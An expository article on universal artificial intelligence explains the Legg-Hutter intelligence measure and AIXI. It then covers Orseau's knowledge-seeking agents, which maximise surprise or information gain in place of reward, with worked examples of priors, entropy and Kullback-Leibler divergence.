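# Knowledge-seeking agents and measuring intelligence by its effects on the world

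## Agents, environments and intelligence as reward earned

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical agent that acts to learn about its world. The idea comes from universal artificial intelligence, a branch of computer science concerned with what an agent would do if it had unlimited computing power and had to learn about its surroundings from scratch. Most agents in that field receive a reward with each observation, a number that indicates how good their situation is. A knowledge-seeking agent receives no reward, and its utility is instead a measure of what it learns.

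The intelligence of knowledge-seeking agents is hard to measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed what is now the best-known formal measure of intelligence, which adds up the reward an agent earns across all computable environments. An agent that ignores reward can score badly on this measure however capable it is. One response is to judge agents by their effects on the world, whatever their goals. The agents and both kinds of measure are based on the same model, in which an agent acts in an environment it does not know.

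### The loop of actions and observations

The agent and the environment take turns sending signals. The agent sends an action from a finite list, such as left, right, up or down. The environment sends back a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, based on everything it has done and observed so far. Legg and Hutter don't specify what carries out the policy, which could be an algorithm, an uncomputable function or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

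A guessing game illustrates the loop between agent and environment. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player's actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds, while always guessing 0 or 2 wins a quarter. If the coins are heavily biased, the player can do better by counting heads and changing the guess once the bias is clear.

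Formally, an environment is a law that gives the probability of each possible next perception, given the whole history of actions and perceptions so far. Legg and Hutter admit only computable laws, meaning that a program can calculate the probabilities. A computable environment can still be random. For example, a very short program can state that each toss of a coin has probability one half of landing heads, even though no program can produce the particular run of heads and tails that a real coin will give. For most purposes, the reader can think of an environment as a program.

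They add one restriction, that the total reward an environment ever pays cannot exceed 1. It removes the need for a separate rule about how much a reward today is worth compared with one next year, because each environment has its own schedule of payments. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then simply the expected total,

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1,$$

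where $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$.

Making reward part of the agent's perception puts the goal inside the environment. To test an agent at chess, one writes an environment that plays chess and rewards a win. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because a measure for arbitrary machines cannot assume that the machine understands instructions. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. Legg and Hutter (2006) concede in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, that a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents and that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state. The most accurate model would separate the agent, the environment, and a goal system that reads the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly. They made the goal system part of the environment for simplicity.

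### The universal prior and AIXI

An agent does not know at first which environment it is in, and no finite history is enough to identify it. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test question, "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" Most people answer 10, but the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four given numbers, and its fifth value is 58. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, which is an application of Occam's razor.

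To turn the razor into a number, one needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long string of random bits almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Applied to environments, $K(\mu)$ is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The universal prior gives each environment the starting weight

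$$w(\mu) = 2^{-K(\mu)},$$

so that every additional bit of program length halves the weight. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a union of two old pieces of advice: Epicurus's, to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence, and Ockham's, to favour the simplest.

The agent then uses Bayes's rule to update the weights as it gains experience. Suppose two environments have complexities of 2 and 3 bits, and so starting weights of 1/4 and 1/8. The agent acts and receives an observation that had probability 1/2 in the simpler environment and probability 1 in the other. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 1/8 for both, so the simpler environment no longer has an advantage. If the observation had had probability 0 in the simpler environment, that environment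 would have been ruled out.

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent for this setting. It considers every computable environment at once and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal prior:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

AIXI reweights the environments after each perception, looks ahead through all the futures they allow, and takes the first action of the best plan. It will give up a small reward now for a larger one later. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ in general, and even if $K$ were known, the look-ahead would take far too long.

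### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter started from definitions of intelligence that psychologists had given over the previous century, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The measure is a formal version of that sentence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, and it represents the wide range of environments. The value $V_\mu^\pi$ represents success at the goal, which each environment defines through its rewards. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. Equal weights are mathematically impossible because there are infinitely many environments, and this weighting also favours agents that use Occam's razor well. AIXI is defined to maximise this sum, so it has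 the highest possible score.

A toy case with only two environments shows the effect of the weights.

| | Complexity | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second environment | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.25. Agent B scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.225. B earns more reward before weighting, 1.3 against 1.1, but A ranks higher because it does better in the simpler environment, which has more weight.

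The measure gives sensible results for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations scores higher than both.

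Legg and Hutter distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty. They imagine an environment with complex relations between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent could spend a lifetime studying this environment, but it is trivial under their measure because every policy, including doing nothing, earns the same reward.

Legg and Hutter include a goal in their definition of intelligence. They grant that an agent might be intelligent in the abstract without having an objective to apply its intelligence to, or without any desire to use it on its environment, but its intelligence would then be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". They are interested in the kind of intelligence that shows when an agent acts to pursue an objective. Their argument is a persuasive reason to exclude agents that pursue no objective,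 but a weaker reason to make the objective a reward that comes from the environment.

### What the score depends on

The measure is uncomputable because $K$ is. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition and leave practical tests, which must approximate it, to later work. Legg and Veness built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in a programming language with only a handful of symbols, treated each program as an environment, discarded those that ran too long, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned in the rest. Short programs appear more often in such a sample, so a plain average already weights environments by simplicity.

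The choice of language is the more serious problem. Complexity is the length of a program on a particular reference machine, and Legg and Veness point out that there is no standard universal machine to use. A machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, gives more weight to environments that can be described compactly with lists. One resembling Prolog, a language of logical rules, gives more weight to environments with a logical structure. In the toy case above, a different machine might need 3 bits for the first environment and 2 for the second. Agent A would then score 0.1625 and agent B 0.2625, which would reverse their ranking.

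Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length, so changing the machine shifts $K$ by at most a constant. But $K$ appears in the exponent of each weight, so a 10-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a badly chosen universal prior can make AIXI stick to a computable policy as poor as doing nothing. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but pays zero forever after the first departure. This environment is itself computable, so a legitimate universal prior can give it a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture only $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is as small as one likes. An AIXI with this prior expects to earn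 less than $\varepsilon$ by departing, so it sticks to the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is more than $\varepsilon$. Experience cannot correct the mistake, because the two environments produce the same observations while the agent conforms, and it never departs to find out which is real.

An AIXI with such a prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the measure when an evaluator uses a different reference machine. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, an evaluator can choose a reference machine that puts the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective.

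They also say that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents. No one can yet say what makes a machine natural, so this answer is incomplete. In the best-known attempt, Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that none exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, a condition that any class of machines well suited to induction would have to meet. Until someone settles the question, a Legg-Hutter score means something only relative to a stated machine.

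The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes this and develops an account of intelligence that does count computation. Legg and Hutter left it out on purpose. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person.

Researchers still use the measure despite these problems. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, with AIXI at the far end. They describe this use as "not literal" and want the measure for its formal grounding. They acknowledge that a critic may doubt whether average performance over all computable worlds is the right standard for systems that have to work in this one. So the measure is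 now mainly a way to describe what more general intelligence would be, and for that purpose its reliance on reward matters more than its being impossible to compute.

### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

An agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward needs a quantity to maximise. Information theory has two candidates, and a coin can illustrate both.

The first is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. An outcome of probability $p$ carries a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit and an event with probability 1/8 carries three. Entropy is the average surprise. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ it is

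$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest a coin can have. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and one that always lands heads has none, because the observer learns nothing from the toss.

Entropy belongs to a single distribution. Kullback-Leibler divergence, from a paper of 1951 by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, compares two. If the coin really lands heads with probability $p$ and a forecaster assumes $q$, the divergence is

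$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is the average extra surprise per toss that comes from using the wrong probability. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten and the forecaster thinks it is fair. Each toss then gives the forecaster 1 bit of surprise. Someone who knew the bias would average 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025), which sets out the two formulas, notes that divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same. Swapping the two distributions can also change its value. If the coin is fair and the forecaster expects nine heads in ten, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

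Entropy and divergence differ most for a fair coin that the observer already knows to be fair. Every toss has an entropy of one bit, but the divergence between the coin and the observer's forecast is zero, and no toss teaches the observer anything about the coin. With more than two outcomes, the divergence is the sum of $p_i \log_2 (p_i/q_i)$ over all outcomes. The outcomes can also be hypotheses about which environment is the true one, with $q$ as the agent's beliefs before an observation and $p$ as its beliefs afterwards.

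### Capable agents that do not want the reward

AIXI learns a great deal, but only as a means to reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores when it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. An environment might have two doors, with a lever behind the left one that gives a steady reward and always looks the same, and a huge library behind the right one that gives no reward. Once AIXI had worked this out, it would go left and stay there. A knowledge-seeking agent of equal power would go right and earn zero, so a device that can only turn left would outscore it in this environment.

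Leike and Hutter describe a more extreme case, a version of AIXI that minimises expected reward. Inverting the rewards turns either agent into the other, so getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. The minimising agent therefore needs as much foresight and skill as AIXI, but the measure ranks it last.

Legg and Hutter's argument for requiring a goal does not rule out these agents, because each has an objective and acts to achieve it, and an observer could watch it do so. Unlike AIXI, they do not pursue reward, so their scores depend on whether an environment happens to reward things they would have done anyway. If reward earned is the wrong measure for such an agent, what should an evaluator measure instead?

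## Agents that seek surprise

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as an alternative to AIXI. He points out that AIXI has no task until a "teacher" defines its rewards, so it is not fully autonomous. In the 2014 journal version, he adds that one can therefore argue AIXI is an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

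Orseau had proved in 2010 that AIXI can also stop exploring too early. Suppose AIXI has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 every time, and the second has given no reward so far. AIXI assigns some probability to the second action starting to give rewards, but every failed try lowers that probability, and every try means giving up a reward of 1/2. Eventually the expected gain from another try no longer makes up for the lost reward, and AIXI never tries the second action again. Now take a world that is identical through AIXI's last try, but where the second action gives a reward of 1 every time after that. AIXI receives the same observations in both worlds, so it keeps collecting 1/2 when it could get 1.

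*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis that implements AIXI and several related agents in software, gives the general result. For any agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, there is an environment in which it eventually falls short of the best achievable value by 1/2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and never recovers. Unlike Leike and Hutter's result about badly chosen priors, this one holds for every such prior.

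Orseau places his knowledge-seeking agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction uses the universal prior to predict a sequence and takes no actions. Orseau's agent acts and plans as AIXI does, but only to explore its world.

### Utility and the horizon function

Orseau's general agent replaces reward with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to any history $h$ of actions and observations. Aslanides calls this a utility agent. AIXI is the special case in which the utility of a history is the last reward in it.

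The agent also needs a horizon function, $\gamma(t,k)$, which states how much an agent planning at time $t$ cares about its utility at a future time $k$. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, combine the two in one formula for the value of a history:

$$v_t(h) = \gamma(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\; v_t(hao).$$

Here $|h|$ is the length of the history, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability the agent gives to observation $o$ if it takes action $a$ after $h$. The first term is the utility of the history, weighted by the horizon function. For the second term, the agent averages over the observations that might follow each action, assuming it will keep choosing well afterward, and takes the action with the highest average.

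Ring and Orseau obtain different agents by changing only the utility and horizon functions. Their reinforcement learner counts the rewards of the next $m$ steps equally. Their goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the moment it reaches its goal, and its horizon function halves the weight with each step, so it prefers to reach the goal sooner. Their knowledge-seeking agent puts all the weight on a single step, $m$ steps ahead, because its aim is to know as much as possible by then.

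A horizon function can make an agent put off exploring forever. Suppose the agent has one closed box left to open, and it counts only what it will know ten steps from now. Opening the box now and opening it on the tenth step have the same value. If the agent waits a step, the deadline also moves back a step, and the agent faces the same tie. Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed ordering of the actions, so if "wait" comes before "open", the agent never opens the box. A horizon that gives some weight to every step removes the tie, because the agent benefits from the knowledge for longer if it opens the box early.

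### The square and entropy-seeking versions

Both of the early knowledge-seeking agents get their utility from $\rho(h)$, the probability that the agent's prior gave to the observations in its history, given the actions it took. The square version has the utility

$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

and the entropy-seeking version has

$$u(h) = -\log_2 \rho(h).$$

Both utilities rise as the history becomes less probable, so both agents look for observations they find hard to predict. The names come from the expected utility of a single observation. Each outcome $o$ occurs with probability $\rho(o)$, so the expected utility is $-\sum_o \rho(o)^2$ for the square version and $-\sum_o \rho(o)\log_2\rho(o)$, the entropy of the observation, for the entropy-seeking version.

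Surprise is a reasonable stand-in for knowledge if the world is deterministic. A deterministic environment gives exactly one observation in response to each sequence of actions, so each hypothesis either predicts what the agent sees or is ruled out. The probability of a history is then the total prior weight of the environments that would have produced it:

$$\rho(h) = \sum_{\mu \text{ consistent with } h} w(\mu).$$

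Suppose three environments have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the agent makes an observation that only the last one predicts. The observation had a probability of 1/4, and it eliminates the other 3/4 of the weight. An observation of probability $p$ leaves a fraction $p$ of the current weight, so less probable observations rule out more. This does not hold in random worlds, where an observation can also be improbable because it is noise.

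The agent never rules out the true environment, so $\rho(h)$ never falls below that environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The total surprise over the agent's life therefore cannot exceed $K(\mu)$ bits. For example, if the environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the agent's total surprise is at most 1,000 bits, however long it lives. Ring and Orseau say that an agent with the universal prior tries to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity of its knowledge about the environment.

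In defining the two agents, Ring and Orseau score the whole history, as does *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of these agents, while Aslanides scores each new observation separately. This makes little difference for the entropy-seeking version, because the probabilities of successive observations multiply and so their logarithms add. It matters more for the square version. If two observations each had a probability of 1/2, scoring them separately gives −1/2 each, or −1 in total, while scoring the two-step history gives −1/4.

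### Ten hypotheses and two experiments

The two versions can rank experiments differently. Suppose an agent has ten deterministic hypotheses left, all equally likely, and time for one more action. If it takes action X, five hypotheses predict one observation and five predict another. If it takes action Y, seven hypotheses predict the same observation, and the other three each predict a different one.

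| | How the hypotheses split | Expected utility, entropy-seeking version | Expected utility, square version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action X | 5 / 5 | 1.00 bits | −0.50 |
| Action Y | 7 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.36 bits | −0.52 |

For action Y, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.36 bits, and the square version's expected utility is −(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = −0.52. The entropy-seeking agent chooses Y, and the square agent chooses X.

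The square agent minimises the average number of hypotheses that survive. Action X always leaves five. Action Y leaves seven with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3, which averages 5.2, so the square agent prefers X. The entropy-seeking agent counts how many times the number of hypotheses halves, so it values going from two hypotheses to one as much as going from ten to five. It prefers Y because Y has a 30% chance of leaving only one hypothesis.

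The two versions disagree because the agent doesn't have time to take enough actions to separate all ten hypotheses. If it did, both would prefer full separation to any coarser result, since it scores 3.32 bits on one scale and −0.10 on the other, the best possible on each.

Aslanides compares the two utilities for single observations. They are nearly the same, apart from a constant, when the probability is between 0.5 and 1, but they diverge for rare observations. If an observation's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its square utility rises by only 0.099, from −0.1 to −0.001. Its entropy-seeking utility rises from 3.3 to 10 bits, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The entropy-seeking agent will therefore gamble on a very rare observation that the square agent values barely more than a moderately rare one.

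### The optimality theorem

Orseau proved that a knowledge-seeking agent eventually behaves as well as possible by its own standard. Orseau compared it with an informed agent that has the same utility and horizon functions but already knows which environment it is in. The informed agent still calculates surprise with the learner's prior, like a guide who knows a city well and picks the route that will most surprise a visitor.

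By the theorem, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that the difference between the best achievable value and the value of its policy goes to zero over time with probability one. A weakly optimal agent only has to bring the average difference to zero, so it could still have occasional bad periods forever. The theorem requires the environment to be computable and deterministic, and Orseau proved it for a certain class of horizon functions. Aslanides states it for both the square and the entropy-seeking versions.

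The following argument is a reconstruction for one simple case, not Orseau's own proof. It concerns an entropy-seeking agent with finitely many possible actions and observations, and a horizon function that reduces the weight of each later step by a fixed factor.

The agent's total surprise cannot exceed $K(\mu)$ bits, so its surprise per step and the value of its policy must both go to zero. The agent is then optimal only if the best achievable value also goes to zero.

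Suppose it does not. Then, again and again, some plan would give the agent a surprise worth at least $\varepsilon$ in the true environment. The agent does not know which environment is true, but it always gives the true one a weight of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Surprise is never negative, so the other hypotheses cannot cancel this out, and the agent expects at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\varepsilon$ from that plan. It follows the plan it expects to be best, so it expects at least as much from the plan it follows.

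The agent therefore has at least some fixed amount of uncertainty about how its plan will turn out within some fixed number of steps. Since there are finitely many possible outcomes, none is close to certain, so whichever one occurs will eliminate at least some fixed fraction of the remaining weight. If this kept happening, $\rho(h)$ would shrink to zero. But $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the best achievable value must go to zero.

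In this simple case, even the guide eventually can't find a plan that would surprise the agent by much within its horizon. The agent therefore also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, up to that horizon. A reward-seeking agent with the same prior generally doesn't. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that such an agent learns the value of its own policy but not what its other options would have led to.

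The theorem limits the total amount of surprise to $K(\mu)$ bits, but it doesn't limit how long the agent might have to wait for the last few bits, which could be an extremely long time. The agent also doesn't necessarily identify the true environment. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can rule this out by looking at emeralds next Wednesday, but a version with a later date will always remain.

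Traps are a more serious problem. A trap is a situation that the agent can never leave and in which its actions no longer matter. All policies are then equally good, so a trapped agent counts as optimal. Aslanides adds that in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. He concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good standard for general environments. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to enter a trap on purpose, because it would learn nothing new there, but the theorem does not rule out its entering one by mistake.

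### Exploration as exploitation

Agents that seek reward have to choose between exploitation (collecting the rewards they already know about) and exploration (looking for better ones). In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that for a knowledge-seeking agent "exploration is exploitation". Its goal is discovery, so it gives up nothing by exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also states that these agents can focus solely on exploration instead of balancing it against exploitation.

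In the world with two actions, AIXI gives up a reward of 1/2 each time it tries the second action, and eventually decides that this isn't worth it. But a knowledge-seeking agent loses almost nothing by leaving the first action, because it already knows what that action does. Trying the second action has some value as long as its result is in doubt, so the agent will try it again and find out whether the result has changed.

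Orseau also said that this unites epistemic rationality, which is about having accurate beliefs, with instrumental rationality, which is about achieving one's goals. That is true in the sense that the agent's goal is to learn, but the agent still faces difficult choices. The choice between a small discovery nearby and a larger one a hundred steps away depends on its horizon function, and the choice between experiments like X and Y depends on how it measures surprise.

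A knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher to give it rewards, but a designer still has to choose its utility function, horizon function and prior, which limits the claim that it is fully autonomous. Aslanides describes knowledge as an objective quantity only "up to a choice of model class and prior". Two agents whose priors use different reference machines could therefore find different things surprising in the same world and explore it in a different order.

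### Utility when a hypothesis stops predicting

The universal prior also includes some programs that eventually stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. As a result, the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1.

Leike and Hutter show that the missing probability can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. In their example, the agent has two equally likely hypotheses and a choice of two actions. Action α gives observation 0 with probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis, and observation 1 with probability 0.1 under the second. Action β gives observation 0 with probability 0.5 under both. In each case, the world ends if the agent doesn't get the observation. The agent can only tell the hypotheses apart by taking α. But the formula for entropy gives α a value of 2 × 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.43 and β a value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent chooses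 β and learns nothing.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this. Each of the two observations after α then has probability 1/2 and is worth 1 bit, while the single observation after β is certain and is worth 0 bits. Leike and Hutter use rescaled probabilities in their own definition. They show that if such an agent has a finite lifetime, a program can approximate a nearly optimal policy for it. The program's answers eventually settle on the right one, although no one can tell when they have settled.

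Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, take a more general approach, replacing AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. If the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy always exists. Otherwise, there may be none. For example, they imagine a button that gives a total utility of $1 - 1/t$ if the agent first presses it at step $t$. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step would always be better.

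Wyeth and Hutter say that Orseau's general agent "hints at" this wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously, and that their own treatment covers the square and entropy-seeking agents. The second claim is easy to see for agents with a finite lifetime, because their utility depends only on a finite part of the history and is therefore continuous. The definition also requires utility to be positive, and adding a constant to the square utility makes it so without changing the agent's choices.

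They consider two ways to interpret the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, in which case someone has to decide how much a history that ends early is worth. It could also represent complete ignorance about what comes next, and their method then assumes the worst possible continuation.

The interpretation of the missing probability can change what an agent should do. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before, starting at 1/2. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, with no reward afterwards, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst possible continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because no lower reward exists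 in this world. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They find that interpreting it as ignorance can make a policy's value easier to compute, but they do not think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. The choice of interpretation may matter less for an entropy-seeking agent than for a reward-seeking one. An entropy-seeking agent can't lose surprise it has already had, so a history that breaks off can keep the utility it had reached. The worst continuation would add only the surprise of the most predictable future, which is often close to zero.

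## Agents that seek information about which world they are in

In a random world, an entropy-seeking agent never runs out of surprise. If it finds a button that tosses a fair coin, each press gives it 1 bit of surprise, even after a million presses have left it nothing to learn about the button. The limit of $K(\mu)$ bits on its total surprise holds only in deterministic environments.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proposed an agent without this defect, called KL-KSA after Kullback and Leibler. It seeks observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. If every hypothesis gives a coin the same chance of landing heads, a toss changes none of those beliefs, so the agent gives the toss no value.

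### Information gain

Let $w(\nu)$ be the agent's current belief that it is in environment $\nu$. Its uncertainty about the environment is the entropy of these beliefs,

$$H(w) = -\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu).$$

An agent with eight equally likely hypotheses about its environment has 3 bits of uncertainty, and one that is sure of its environment has none. The information gain from an observation is how much this uncertainty falls when the agent updates its beliefs.

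The agent has to choose an action before it knows what it will observe, so it averages over the possible observations. If $\rho(o)$ is the probability it gives to observation $o$ after some action, and $w_o$ is what it would believe after seeing $o$, the expected gain from the action is

$$G = H(w) - \sum_o \rho(o)\,H(w_o).$$

This is the mutual information between the environment and the observation, meaning the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity can also be calculated from the observation's side:

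$$G = H(\rho) - \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,H(\nu).$$

Here $H(\rho)$ is the entropy of the next observation under the agent's current beliefs, and $H(\nu)$ is the entropy it would have if the agent knew it was in $\nu$. The entropy-seeking agent maximises $H(\rho)$ alone. The information-seeking agent subtracts the entropy that would remain if it knew the environment, which is noise. A deterministic world has no noise, so the two agents maximise the same quantity.

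The agent's forecast is the average of its hypotheses' forecasts, $\rho(o) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(o)$. Substituting this into $H(\rho)$ and collecting terms gives a third form:

$$G = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_o \nu(o)\log_2\frac{\nu(o)}{\rho(o)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,D(\nu\,\|\,\rho).$$

The expected gain is therefore the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each hypothesis's forecast and the agent's own, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each hypothesis. An action is informative when the agent's hypotheses predict different results for it.

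The agent plans like the earlier knowledge-seeking agents, with information gain as its utility. Gains from successive observations add up, because the uncertainty left after one observation is the starting point for the next. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) compares several goals that agents can have without an outside reward. It writes the information-gain objective as the mutual information between an agent's future sensor values and the unknown parameters of its environment, and traces the idea to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

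### Two buttons

Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which shows heads or tails when pressed. The fair button shows heads with probability 1/2 under every hypothesis. The biased button shows heads with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, and the agent starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely.

At first, both buttons have an entropy of 1 bit, since the agent expects heads half the time from either. If the agent knew the true hypothesis, the biased button's entropy would be 0.47 bits, so pressing it has an expected gain of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The fair button's entropy would still be 1 bit, so pressing it has an expected gain of zero.

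Calculating the change in the agent's beliefs gives the same answer. The agent's belief in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if the biased button shows heads and falls to 0.1 if it shows tails. Either way, the agent's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

The following table shows how the values change as the agent presses the biased button and sees heads each time.

| Results so far | Belief in the likelier hypothesis | Entropy of fair button | Entropy of biased button | Expected gain from biased button |
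|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |
| One head | 0.90 | 1 bit | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Two heads | 0.988 | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | 0.03 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent is at first indifferent between the two buttons. If it presses the biased button, the next press of that button is worth only 0.68 bits to it, so it moves to the fair button and stays there forever. If it breaks the first tie in favor of the fair button, it learns nothing from the press, faces the same tie again, and never presses the biased button.

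The information-seeking agent keeps pressing the biased button because the expected gain from each press shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, while the expected gain from the fair button is always zero. If the world contained anything else to learn about, the agent would soon switch to that. Its total expected gain from these buttons can't exceed 1 bit, however long it keeps pressing, because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

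A single observation can also make the agent less certain. If the biased button shows heads and then tails, the agent's beliefs return to 50/50 and its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* measures information gain as the fall in uncertainty, which is −0.53 bits for the tails. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* instead uses the divergence between the agent's new and old beliefs, which is never negative and is 0.74 bits for the tails. The two scores have the same average over possible observations, 0.21 bits for this press, so the choice between them does not affect the agent's plans.

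### Learning about actions it does not take

Orseau and colleagues define the agent for any countable list of possible environments, including random ones, and any prior over them. They focus on the list of all computable random environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. They show that the agent learns enough about the true environment to predict what would happen if it took actions other than the ones it chooses. In a random world, predicting a consequence means knowing its probability, so an agent that has learned all about a fair coin still can't tell how the next toss will land.

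The reason is easiest to see when the true environment is on the agent's list, the prior has finite entropy, and the horizon function reduces the weight of each later step by a fixed factor. The argument below is a reconstruction for this case, not the published proof.

The agent can't expect to remove more uncertainty than it started with, so its expected information gains over its whole life add up to at most the entropy of its prior. The value of its policy must therefore go to zero. Since the agent always follows the plan with the highest expected gain, the expected gain from every other plan must go to zero too.

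The expected gain from a plan is a weighted sum of nonnegative divergences, including the one between the true environment's forecast and the agent's. With probability one, the agent's belief in the true environment stays above some positive level, so that term in the sum can vanish only if the divergence itself goes to zero. The agent's forecast for every plan therefore approaches the truth, at least over the steps that carry most of the weight in its horizon function.

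In the button example, an agent that ignored the biased button would always have a plan worth 0.53 bits available, so it could not keep ignoring the button while gaining no information elsewhere. AIXI has no such incentive to try actions with unknown results.

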